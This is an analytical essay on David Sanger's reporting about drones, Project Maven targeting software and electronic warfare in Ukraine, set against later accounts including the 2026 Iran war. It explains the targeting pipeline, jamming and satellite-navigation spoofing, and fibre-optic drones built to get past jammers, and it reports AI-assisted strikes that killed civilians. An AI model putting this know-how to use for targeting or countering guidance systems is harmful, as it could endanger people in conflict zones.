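# David E. Sanger's reporting on drones and AI-enabled warfare in Ukraine

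## Sanger, his sources and the idea of Ukraine as a laboratory

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times. In articles, interviews and a book from 2023 and 2024, he described wartime Ukraine as a place where the United States tried out new military technology, above all software for finding targets, networks of small satellites, and drones. He relied largely on the American officials, officers and executives involved in those trials, and he was often sceptical about what the technology achieved.

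Sanger joined the Times in 1982, two months after leaving college. By his own account in The Conference Board's *David Sanger*, he reported on the early days of Silicon Valley, ran the Tokyo bureau, and then moved to Washington, where he has covered every president since Bill Clinton. He served on three teams that won Pulitzer Prizes, most recently for work on Russia's role in the 2016 American election. His previous book, *The Perfect Weapon* (2018), was about cyber conflict. He is still reporting, and in November 2026 President Trump called him a "lowlife" over an article, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls NYT Reporter a 'Lowlife'* (2026).

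Mary K. Brooks, a researcher and documentary maker, worked with Sanger on *The Perfect Weapon* and again on *New Cold Wars*, the 2024 book that contains most of this material. In *China's Rise and Russia's Invasion*, an interview the pair gave to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Brooks described travelling with Sanger to Finland, Taiwan and India to question leaders there. Sanger said he also wanted the view of someone from another generation. Brooks grew up after the Berlin Wall fell, and the two argued from the start over whether "new Cold War" was the right name for what they were describing.

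The texts and interviews run in this order:

- May 2023: a Times article on AI in weapons, which the paper's Spanish edition carried on May 10 as Sanger's *El nuevo temor relacionado con la IA* (2023).
- Shortly before April 16, 2024: the Wilson Center interview with Sanger and Brooks.
- April 16, 2024: *New Cold Wars*, a history of American rivalry with Russia and China in which military technology in Ukraine is one strand. Kirkus Reviews (2024) credits both Sanger and Brooks.
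- April 18, 2024: a conversation with Walter Isaacson, PBS's *David Sanger on "New Cold Wars" and the Return of Superpower Conflict* (2024).
- April 23, 2024: a Times article that Sanger adapted from the book, on targeting software and drones. An extract from the book on the same subject is the Australian Financial Review's *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine*.
- April 29, 2024: a second public television interview, with Nick Schifrin, PBS News Hour's *'New Cold Wars' examines U.S. struggle with China and Russia* (2024).
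- May 2024: a podcast interview with James Lindsay, the Council on Foreign Relations' *America's New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*.

### A testing ground, and its limits

The weekend before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Sanger was at a security conference in Munich, where almost every European leader he met told him that Vladimir Putin was bluffing. Ukraine kept its capital and won back territory, but its 2023 counteroffensive petered out. When the book appeared, the Russians seemed to have regained momentum, and Ukraine was waiting for Congress to release tens of billions of dollars in aid, mostly ammunition and long-range artillery. The House had passed the package by April 21, when Sanger was a guest on "Face the Nation" (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation," April 21, 2024*, 2024).

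That timing explains the tone of the extract in the Australian Financial Review. Sanger is careful there to attribute to many American officials the view that the war has been a "bonanza for the US military". They saw it as a testing ground for Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, and for other fast-changing technologies. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, who had run the evacuation of Kabul airport in 2021, summed up their view: "At the end of the day this became our laboratory."

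Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also called Ukraine "the laboratory in the world on drones" in October 2023, but he meant something different from Donahue. Donahue's "our" refers to the American military, which supplied software and intelligence from outside the fighting and watched what happened. Schmidt was talking about several hundred Ukrainian start-ups that were inventing drones because their country needed them to survive. Sanger's reporting covers both, and the lessons may differ, since the performance of American software in allied hands is weak evidence of how quickly a Ukrainian workshop can redesign a drone.

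Sanger himself stresses the limits of the new technology. He calls the results so far mixed, and writes that it is difficult to get "21st-century data into 19th-century trenches". He argues that Ukraine's survival depended more on fresh deliveries of basic weapons, especially artillery shells, than on anything new. The Russians also adapted faster than the Americans had expected. They barely used their jamming equipment in the first year, but then learned to confuse drones and guided rockets with it. Meanwhile, Pentagon and NATO staff were writing "lessons learned" studies in case their own troops ever had to fight Russia.

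A war cannot isolate the effect of one change, as a laboratory experiment can. In Ukraine the supply of shells, the number of Russian soldiers and the strength of Russian jamming all changed while the new tools were arriving, so neither Ukraine's successes in 2022 nor its failure in 2023 proves whether the targeting software worked. Officers could still learn more limited lessons, such as which equipment broke, which links the Russians could cut, and which of the Pentagon's assumptions were wrong.

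General Mark Milley gave Sanger a frank summary of the last of these. Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American military, until he retired in 2023. "For a while we thought this would be a cyberwar," he said that summer. Then it looked to him and his colleagues like "an old-fashioned World War II tank war", and later, on some days, like World War I.

Sanger had made the first of those mistakes himself. When Lindsay asked him about cyber threats, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had expected Russia to be "much more active" in cyber attacks on the United States and its allies, and that he had been completely wrong. He thinks Moscow held back because it did not want to give NATO a reason to enter the war, and that this is also why Russia fired no missiles at the arms piling up in Poland.

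Sanger was guessing at the Kremlin's motives, as he acknowledged by saying "I think", and his guess fits poorly with *The Perfect Weapon*, where he argued that cyber attacks were valuable because a state could use them to hurt a rival without starting a war. If Russian leaders held back in 2022 because they feared that even a cyber attack might bring NATO in, such attacks were riskier than the book had suggested.

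Russia did use cyber attacks inside Ukraine. Sanger describes an attack on the ground modems of the Viasat satellite network around the start of the invasion, which cut a Ukrainian communications link without touching anything in space. Microsoft detected malware aimed at the Ukrainian government in the hours before Russian troops crossed the border. Later, the Russians timed cyber attacks to coincide with physical ones. The defence Sanger found most striking was improvised, and he said nobody had it in a war plan. Ukrainian law required the state to keep its data on servers inside the country, where missiles could reach them. Microsoft and Amazon pointed this out in the first week of the war, and within a week Ukraine had changed the law and moved its government's records to the cloud.

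### How a strike works

Much of what the Americans tried in Ukraine was meant to speed up the kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. For example, a drone or satellite photographs a Russian howitzer under a camouflage net. An analyst decides that it isn't a decoy and works out its coordinates. An officer chooses a weapon and gives the order, a crew fires, and another drone checks whether the howitzer is still there. Each handover takes time, and the howitzer's crew may drive away before the strike.

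With an FPV ("first-person view") drone, one pilot carries out several of those steps. A camera on a small aircraft sends live video to the pilot's goggles or screen, and the pilot steers by radio, often flying the drone and its explosive charge straight into the target. People also use the word "drone" for quite different machines. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz starts with large aircraft such as the TB2, which circles at around 30,000 feet and launches missiles. He says small quadcopters that watch the ground are now everywhere, leaving no place to hide. He considers one-way attack systems the bigger trend. These may cost $10,000 or more, while an American cruise missile might cost $2 million.

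The pilot's video and steering commands usually travel by radio, and electronic warfare attacks such signals. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency the drone uses. If the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands, or the pilot's screen goes blank. In spoofing, a transmitter sends counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, and a weapon that steers by them calculates a false position and flies to the wrong place.

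A human is *in* the loop when a person must approve each strike, as an FPV pilot does by flying the drone into its target. If the machine acts by itself and a supervisor can only stop it, the human is *on* the loop. Sanger's example is the Patriot air-defence system, which can shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft automatically while a supervisor stands ready to cancel. If jamming cuts the radio link, an operator in the loop can no longer carry out a strike, while a supervisor on the loop can no longer stop one.

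### Who told him, and how far to trust it

Sanger relies on interviews for his reporting. He writes for The Conference Board that he spends his days with members of the president's staff and other national security officials, as well as foreign leaders, members of Congress and academics. He acknowledges that many of these people want to influence what he prints. The Times pays for his travel and for his meals with sources, and he stays away from political fund-raisers.

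In the extract on Ukraine, Sanger names several important speakers: Donahue, Milley, Schmidt, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He leaves others anonymous, including "a top American military official" and a senior Ukrainian general in the scene that introduces the targeting software. An unnamed White House official compares commercial and military satellites, and unnamed field commanders report what did and did not reach the trenches.

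Interviews of this kind are good evidence of what officials intended, believed and argued about at the time. They are most persuasive when a speaker admits something unwelcome, as Milley did. Brooks told the Wilson Center that she had met more candour than she expected, particularly in the quiet moments of a conversation. But she also noticed that many former officials preferred to say that the world had changed under them than to admit they had been wrong. She said the Russia material came easily because everyone wanted to talk about it. Sources who are eager to talk make the book vivid, but they also have their own version of events to promote.

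Sanger described Donahue in the same interview as the first American to go in and help the Ukrainians work out which technologies they could get. BGNES's *The New York Times: US Intelligence Underlies Ukrainian Military Successes*, a news agency's account of a later Times investigation, reports that Donahue offered a Ukrainian counterpart a partnership covering intelligence, strategy, planning and technology. The general who called Ukraine a laboratory was therefore running some of the work he described. Schmidt was putting money into the autonomous drones whose promise he described. Both men knew the subject at first hand, and their involvement doesn't make their statements false, but neither was a neutral judge of the results.

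The interviews cannot show whether the technology worked. The figures in the extract cover contracts, companies, satellites and the price of a drone. They do not show how many targets the software found that soldiers would otherwise have missed, or how Ukrainian units with the new tools compared with units without them. Much of that information is secret, and the officials who hold it often have a programme to defend. The interviews also include no Russian commanders, who could say which Ukrainian strikes hurt them most.

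Reviewers mostly admired the evidence. The retired admiral James Stavridis, in *BOOK REVIEW*, praised the book's "access, sourcing, and anecdotal structure", though he is a former NATO commander with a background similar to that of many of Sanger's sources. The reviewer for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney found the research meticulous but complained that America's allies were "bit-part players". In Business Standard's *Restoring a broken global order*, the reviewer called one unnamed adviser's remark a rare anonymous quotation, but such quotations are less rare in the Ukraine passages than in the book as a whole. Michael Kimmage, a historian writing in CSIS's *From Cold War to Cold Wars*, liked the clear narrative but thought Sanger too gloomy about Ukraine after the failed counteroffensive, and faulted him for "too much certitude" in treating a negotiated end to the war as almost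 inevitable. Latham and Leybold, in *Review*, objected that Sanger relied too often on a Cold War framework and underrated economic and technological competition. The objection about competition is hard to reconcile with his long treatment of Taiwan's chip industry, which the Sydney reviewer singled out for praise. Stavridis, Kimmage and the Sydney reviewer were reviewing a book about great powers, and none of them examined whether its claims about drones and targeting software were right.

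## Targeting software: Project Maven and the Pit

By 2017 American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon began Project Maven to develop software that could search the footage for people, vehicles and buildings. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, recounts its history in her book *Project Maven* (2026). In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, she describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, won approval for the project in April 2017 with a simple demonstration. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of the book, Kraus writes that a start-up was paid $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

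Sanger begins the story at Google. In his Times article, reposted as *In Ukraine American Weapons Were Tops Until They Got Toppled*, he writes that the company signed a $9 million contract to help build a tool that would detect potential targets in drone footage. (The figure is "$US14 million" in the Australian Financial Review extract, apparently because an editor converted the sum into Australian dollars but kept the American sign.) Engineers and other employees revolted, arguing that Google should have nothing to do with Maven even if the software would help soldiers tell civilians from militants, and the company backed out.

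Google's exit was slower than Sanger's version suggests. According to Kraus, the company declined to renew the contract, but its algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. The protesters were right about Maven's purpose. Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use it for targeting, Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, though Pentagon officials presented it as an aid to surveillance.

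As war in Ukraine approached, nearly five dozen firms were designing and building parts of Maven. Sanger says Palantir, a data-analysis company that Peter Thiel and Alex Karp co-founded in 2003, was the best at putting the parts together. Cukor had hoped that Google would make him a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click a dot and get its coordinates. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that Cukor took the idea to Palantir after Google left, and that the company hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. Palantir spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other firms, and the pilot grew into the Maven Smart System. The contract came when Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down.

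Officials used early versions of Maven to coordinate resources and track readiness during the pandemic and the evacuation of Kabul. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven also estimated the size of the crowd at the Kabul airfield. Sanger writes that, on the eve of the Ukraine conflict, the system "had never been to war," but Manson's evidence contradicts him. American forces took Maven's algorithms to Somalia in 2017 and to Afghanistan the next year, and used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the leader of Islamic State. Sanger's claim is true only if "it" refers to the combined picture and "war" means a war against another state's army.

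In the Somali trial, the software at first labelled clouds as flying school buses, and the operators disconnected it. It later found a man hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The rise doesn't prove that Maven caused the deaths, particularly as the operators had at first disconnected it, but it counts against the promise that such tools would protect civilians.

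### From an image to a suggested target

In simplified form, software of this kind works as follows.

1. **Collection.** Satellites photograph the ground, drones send back video, and receivers pick up radio traffic. Sanger counted feeds from nearly two dozen Pentagon programmes and commercial sources. Manson's most recent figure is 179 feeds.
2. **Detection.** A computer-vision model, trained on perhaps 10,000 labelled images, searches each picture for objects such as tanks. It treats video as a series of stills. In Somalia the labels flickered on and off because the model would recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next.
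3. **Fusion.** The software puts the detections on a digital map by time and place, alongside intercepts, other reports and the positions of friendly units. This is the common operating picture. Suppose the model marks a truck under some trees, and an intercept places a Russian officer's radio at the same spot. Neither fact means much alone, but together they suggest a command post.
4. **Review.** An analyst looks at the evidence behind a dot and accepts or rejects it. Accepting it produces a suggested target with a location.
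5. **Pairing.** The software works out which aircraft or launcher is close enough and has suitable ammunition.
6. **Approval.** A commander decides whether to strike.

Manson told Hendrix that the people developing the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle that had involved a human. Computers were taking over three of them, and at one of those three the human became a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to hit. But one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept," and an officer can approve suggestions this way without much thought.

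How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong. Its accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar places. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against the jungle. At the start of the Ukraine war, the models had not learned to deal with snow or Russian tanks. The Americans collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. They eventually cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. But long after its deployment there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a patch of front ten kilometres by ten would yield a thousand false alarms, and an analyst who merely clicked "accept" would direct fire at many empty fields.

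### The tablet at the Polish border

Early one morning after the invasion, a top American military official met one of Ukraine's most senior generals on the Polish border. The American had a tablet in his car that ran Maven through Palantir's software and was connected by a Starlink satellite terminal. It displayed many of the feeds that intelligence officers were watching in the Pit, the centre on an American base in Germany. The two men could follow the movements of Russian armoured units and the chatter among Russian troops struggling towards Kyiv.

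As they talked, the American official turned out to know more about where Ukraine's troops were than the general did. The general was certain that his forces had retaken a city. American intelligence suggested that they had not, so the official proposed that the general call one of his field commanders, and the call confirmed that the American was right.

The general was impressed, then angry. He said that if the Americans could see all this, they should be fighting beside the Ukrainians. "We can't do that," the official answered, because President Biden had forbidden it. The official could instead offer an evolving picture of the battlefield.

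Sanger probably heard this story from the American side, since so much of it concerns what the American could see. It is better evidence for the value of combining many feeds than for that of AI, which by Manson's account was poor in those weeks. A Ukrainian commander in the field already knew the truth, and a telephone call was enough to get it from him. The general was mistaken, and the tablet was useful, because bad news was travelling slowly up the Ukrainian chain of command.

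Most of the early help looked less modern. In the first weeks, General Donahue and a few aides passed on news of Russian movements by telephone, according to BGNES. The Ukrainians were suspicious at first. Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commanded their ground forces, asked why he should listen to people who weren't fighting, but he soon saw that the Americans had intelligence his own men could never get.

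### Ukraine's shadow Maven

The Americans gave Ukraine a version of Maven that did not draw on their most sensitive intelligence or most advanced systems. The Ukrainians improved quickly and built what Sanger calls "a sort of shadow Project Maven", using commercial satellite images from Maxar and Planet Labs and posts collected from Twitter and Telegram. Photographs on Instagram, some of them taken by Russian soldiers, often showed trenches or camouflaged rocket launchers. An analyst can locate such a photograph by matching a road, a tree line or a damaged roof with a satellite image.

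Russian soldiers also revealed their positions by leaving their phones on. A working phone transmits regularly, so a cluster of phones in a wood may reveal a unit hidden from cameras. Sanger reports that the phone data, together with drone video, became a crucial source of precise locations. Civilians also supplied information. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that people with smartphones carry sensors that can broadcast information faster than an army can.

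The Americans also used social media, but partly for a different purpose. Manson says they analysed posts to see whether people in an area were losing the will to resist or turning towards Russia, which helped them decide where support was most needed. The Ukrainian effort also had contact with the companies behind the American one. Bergengruen (2024) reported in TIME that Karp, Palantir's chief executive, crossed into Ukraine on foot on June 1, 2022, and was in the presidential bunker in Kyiv the next day.

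Sanger says the flow of information helped Ukraine hit Russian artillery, but he calls the results "mixed" because commanders got a large, readable picture of Russian movements and soldiers in the trenches did not. The hope had been that the soldiers would see it on phones or tablets, but field commanders told him this had never happened.

Manson heard a more favorable assessment. In the Literary Review, David quotes her account of how Maven helped Ukrainians use HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for satellite-guided rockets, against ammunition stores, fuel depots and command posts far behind the front. A year later, upgrades helped them find mobile targets such as missile launchers and radars. A Ukrainian officer told her that the effect in those months "was huge".

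Both judgments can be right, because they concern different users. A few dozen launcher crews, taking coordinates from a headquarters, need only a short list of good targets and a secure link. Thousands of infantrymen would need devices, power and a working connection under fire. They want to know whether anyone is behind the next hedge, and that may change within minutes. Sanger was also writing after Russian interference had begun to send some HIMARS rockets off course.

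### How precise was the American help?

Biden had said that Russia must not win, but also that the United States must "avoid World War III". Sanger writes that the officers in the Pit therefore pointed the Ukrainians in the right direction but did not give them precise targeting data. He made the guidance sound even vaguer on television, where he imagined the Americans saying, "kind of look generally over here" (PBS transcript by Schifrin and Dodd).

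Eleven months after Sanger's article, his colleague Adam Entous described a much more direct American role in targeting. His investigation *The Partnership*, which The New York Times (2025) published in March of that year, concerns an American headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany. Its intelligence centre was probably the place Sanger calls the Pit, or part of it. Officers from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies worked there in the basement of an auditorium. Each morning American and Ukrainian officers upstairs chose the most valuable targets, and the people in the basement located them. The Ukrainians then received the coordinates on a secure cloud, sorted by priority, with no explanation of how the Americans had found them. When they asked why they should believe the list, Donahue replied, "Just trust that when you shoot, it will hit it".

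The first trial, in May 2022, shows how closely the Americans and Ukrainians worked together. The target was a Zoopark, a Russian radar vehicle that tracks incoming shells to find the gun that fired them. The plan was for Ukrainian gunners to fire at the Russian lines so that the Zoopark's crew would switch on the radar and the Americans could locate it. Donahue checked satellite images to make sure that the Zoopark and the Ukrainian howitzer were where they should be. The howitzer crew then fired and destroyed the Zoopark.

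American control tightened once HIMARS arrived. According to BGNES's account of the investigation, Donahue's staff reviewed the Ukrainians' target lists and advised on the timing of strikes. The Ukrainians were to fire only at coordinates the Americans had supplied, and each launch required an electronic card that the Americans could deactivate. Officials had earlier given The Washington Post a milder version, which The Atlas News summarises. A Ukrainian official said his side almost never used such weapons without first confirming the coordinates with the Americans. An American official insisted that Ukraine did not ask for approval and that the help was purely advisory, though he said it included "precise targeting information".

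Sanger and Entous agree that Biden set limits, that the Americans provided intelligence from Germany, and that Ukrainians fired the weapons. They disagree about whether the Americans sent locations exact enough to fire on, and about what the Ukrainians saw. Sanger describes an evolving picture of the battlefield, while Entous describes a list of coordinates.

The dates explain little of this. Sanger wrote in the present tense in April 2024, almost two years after the Americans began supplying coordinates for locations inside Ukraine. The rules that changed after his article appeared concerned where the Americans would help. After a Russian attack in May 2024, Biden let Wiesbaden support strikes inside a zone on Russian soil, and he later widened the permission. Before that, the Americans supplied no locations in Russia, nor the whereabouts of its most senior leaders.

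American officers had argued over whether it was provocative to call a target a target, and their intelligence chief in Europe settled on "points of interest". One official told Entous that if anyone asked whether you had passed a target to the Ukrainians, "you can legitimately not be lying when you say ...". The Americans sent 70 points on some days, and 267 on the busiest. Kraus reports from Manson's book that the packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and "slightly imprecise location data", which may best explain Sanger's wording. An officer could truthfully say that such a package fell short of precise targeting data, since the Ukrainians might need a drone to confirm the exact spot.

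That explanation works for a howitzer crew with a drone overhead, but not for HIMARS. A satellite-guided rocket flies to the coordinates its crew has entered and can't search for a target nearby, so if the Ukrainians fired only on American coordinates, those coordinates had to be accurate. Careful wording could also let the Americans pass on the location of a headquarters and still say they hadn't targeted the generals inside. Osborn reported in *Pentagon Denies Helping Ukraine 'Target' Russian Generals* that the Pentagon denied providing precision targeting of Russian leaders. Yet in mid-2022 the Americans repeatedly located the headquarters of Russia's 58th Army, and Ukrainian rockets killed generals there.

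The two reporters also had different access. Sanger wrote while the operation was running and Biden was in office, when his American sources had good reason to keep to the official language. Entous published after Biden had left office, drawing on more than 300 interviews in ten countries, and Ukrainian participants such as General Mykhailo Zabrodskyi spoke to him on the record. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has since confirmed the headquarters' importance, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zaluzhnyi reveals role of Wiesbaden HQ in war effort*. Entous's account is more convincing. Sanger's fairly reports how officials described their rules in 2024, but it understates what they were doing under those rules.

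### Maven after Ukraine

Every American combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. Manson reports that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. In the war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces used Maven with Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) attributes that pace to decades of accumulated data, so the software does not deserve all the credit. The pace did not bring victory. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the American commander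 reported in July that his target list was mostly exhausted, while in late November Iran was still striking American forces. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations, whose reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI; the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when the software leaves so little time to intervene. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards, because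 the military then couldn't tell whether its tools were making things better or worse.

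## Cheap drones, Russian jamming and the lessons American forces drew

In the summer of 2023, while American officers in Germany were sorting satellite images, Ukrainian high-school students were building drones by hand in a long-neglected factory in a Kyiv suburb. They soldered together Chinese-supplied components and mounted them on carbon-fibre frames. Each drone cost about $350, Sanger writes in the Australian Financial Review extract. Soldiers at the front strapped on an explosive charge of about two pounds, meant to immobilise an armoured vehicle or kill an artillery crew. Sanger compares the drones to disposable razors because each flew only once.

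The factory could barely get enough parts, and China was selling parts to Russia too. Ukraine has since solved the assembly problem. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The supply of parts is still a weakness. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) cites a December 2025 industry assessment which found that Ukraine had localised about 85 per cent of its frame production but only 25 per cent of its production of motors, flight controllers and thermal cameras.

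### From launch to impact

An FPV attack often begins with a reconnaissance drone hovering over the Russian lines. Its crew spots a truck under some trees and marks the place on Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map. A few miles away, in a bunker or a line of trees, a second crew fits a battery and a charge to an FPV drone and launches it. The pilot usually navigates by landmarks, because satellite navigation is unreliable near the front. Close to the truck, the pilot picks a weak spot and dives, and the charge explodes on impact. The reconnaissance drone films the result. If the truck can still move, the second crew sends another FPV.

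A drone's small charge is dangerous because the pilot can choose exactly where it hits. *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky* (Santora, Jakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Ukrainian crew who were not much alarmed when a mortar round hit the roof of their American Bradley fighting vehicle. Pilots then aimed small drones at the vehicle's weakest points, and one hit the hatch above the commander and tore off his arm.

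Sanger compares these drones with the "exquisite" $10 million models that the United States is used to building. One of those costs as much as about 28,600 drones from the Kyiv workshop, but the two aircraft do different jobs. A large military drone can watch a wide area for hours, carry good sensors and return, while an FPV drone makes one short flight and depends on other people and machines to find its target. The $350 price apparently excludes the explosive, and certainly excludes the pilot's training and the reconnaissance drone overhead.

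Many cheap drones also miss. If one in ten hit its target, each hit would use up $3,500 worth of drones, still far less than the price of a tank. The United States gave Ukraine 31 Abrams tanks in 2023, and by March 2025, 19 of them had been destroyed, damaged or captured, many after drone attacks. It is more useful to compare the cost of small drones with the price of the tank, or of the shell otherwise needed to stop it, than with the price of a large drone.

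### Jamming the link

An FPV drone's radio link is weak by design, and a signal in open air fades with the square of distance. Suppose a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a Russian jammer. The pilot is fifty times farther away, so if both transmitters have the same power, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times stronger at the drone, and the drone drifts or falls. The jammer's advantage grows as the drone nears its target, when the pilot most needs control.

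Russian troops brought down large numbers of FPV drones this way before 2024. In the spring of that year, Schwennesen and colleagues write, Ukrainian programmers spread new software for the drones' receivers and flight controllers that encrypted the commands and switched frequencies. The Russians turned to jamming the video instead. A strong signal aimed at the pilot's ground station can black out the picture even while the commands get through. Ukrainian crews responded by using relay drones and unfamiliar frequencies. Sanger's article, which describes Russian jammers confusing waves of drones, appeared in April 2024, while this change was under way.

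Jammers can't block a drone's commands and video if they travel through a cable. The drone unwinds the cable, a hair-thin optical fibre, as it flies. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented one such Russian drone on March 7, 2024, about six weeks before Sanger's book came out. A developer told Molloy that one Ukrainian company had built its own in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. By January 2026 both armies were typically flying these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, and some later reached 40 or 50.

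Fibre-optic drones carry less explosive because the spool is heavy, and their cable catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Other drones still use radio, but onboard software steers the last part of the attack if the link fails.

Sanger's finding that Russia adapted faster than the Americans had expected holds up well, although Schwennesen and colleagues judge Russia's innovation cycles markedly slower than Ukraine's. Russian officials at first derided a Russian developer's encrypted radio link, for example. But once a design works, Russia can produce it in huge numbers, as it did with fibre-optic drones, using spools from Chinese factories. Sanger's claim that Russia barely used electronic warfare in the first year is probably too strong. Schwennesen and colleagues cite a study of the fighting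 between February and July 2022 for their account of Russian jamming before 2024.

Sanger also reports that the Russians blew American-made drones "out of the sky with ease" in 2023. He doesn't name the models, say how many were lost, or specify whether guns or jammers brought them down. Front-line units in Kramatorsk told Schwennesen's team that the Switchblade, an American one-way attack drone, was "not up to the job". That supports Sanger's general point, though it is the opinion of a few units about one model.

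### How a guided rocket goes astray

HIMARS launchers fire rockets that work out their position by timing signals from navigation satellites. The signals travel more than 12,000 miles and are very faint when they arrive. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals with slightly altered timing. If these make a rocket calculate that it is 100 metres east of its true position, it steers west and lands 100 metres west of the target. If a jammer drowns out the real signals instead, the rocket must estimate its position from its own movements, and small errors build up until it lands.

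Sanger wrote only that the Russians had misdirected HIMARS rockets "at times". A few weeks later, The Washington Post published details from Ukrainian officials and confidential Ukrainian assessments. The officials described ground-based jammers whose signals spread upwards in a cone and interfered with any guided weapon passing through it. A HIMARS rocket could miss by 50 feet or more. That may not matter against a large ammunition depot, but one official said a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge "ends up in the water" if it is ten metres off.

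The officials disagreed about how bad the problem was. One said that HIMARS had become "completely ineffective" in the second year, while the newspaper reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective. The assessments did not measure the rockets' accuracy, so the evidence supports little more than Sanger's cautious "at times".

They did include figures for other American weapons. More than half of the Excalibur guided artillery shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months the rate had fallen below 10 per cent, although the Ukrainians were by then firing far fewer and could not observe many of the impacts. Washington stopped sending the shells. JDAM guided bombs arrived in February 2023 and within weeks began missing their targets, by as much as three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, but the Russians stepped up their jamming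 and the hit rate fell again in July, though it stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 bombs hit their targets. Jamming affected some satellite-guided weapons far more than others, and the speed of repairs mattered as much as the original design.

### Small satellites and distant servers

Sanger told the Council on Foreign Relations that America's satellites, at $5 billion each, were "sitting ducks" for China and to some degree for Russia. He wanted something more like Starlink, the network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had 4,700 small satellites when he was writing. An enemy could cripple a whole American service by destroying one satellite, while the loss of a dozen would barely affect Starlink. In Ukraine, Starlink was often the only connection between soldiers and their headquarters.

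The Pentagon had already set up a Space Development Agency in 2019 to build networks of small satellites, so the war demonstrated an idea it was already pursuing. Sanger makes the change of mind sound more sudden than it was. He also did not stress a weakness that the war has exposed. An army that relies on a private network can lose access through a decision about who may connect, even if the satellites are untouched. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones, which Russian pilots had been steering by live video.

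Sanger says that transferring government records to foreign servers "kept Ukraine afloat". *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026), a US Army War College study, recommends that American and NATO planners learn from Ukraine's offshore storage and its partnerships with private companies. Officials still need a working link to read records kept abroad, and Sanger says Starlink let the Ukrainians reach their own data.

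### Disposable drones and the shells they could not replace

Drones have become far more important since Sanger reported on this subject. In March 2025 a senior Ukrainian member of parliament told Santora and colleagues, also of the Times, that drones caused about 70 per cent of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. Molloy and Zagorodnyuk both put the figure at around 80 per cent or more in 2026, though they count mainly Russian casualties.

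These percentages come largely from Ukrainian officials and commanders, and they are easy to misread. An FPV drone films its own attack, so its hits are more likely to be recorded than those of a shell, which may go unseen. Drones and artillery also often work together. Molloy reports that drones supply 86 per cent of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data, so a drone may find the soldiers whom a howitzer then kills. The drones' share also rose partly because Ukraine was short of shells. Even if the true figure is well below 80 per cent, cheap drones would be hard to dismiss as unimportant.

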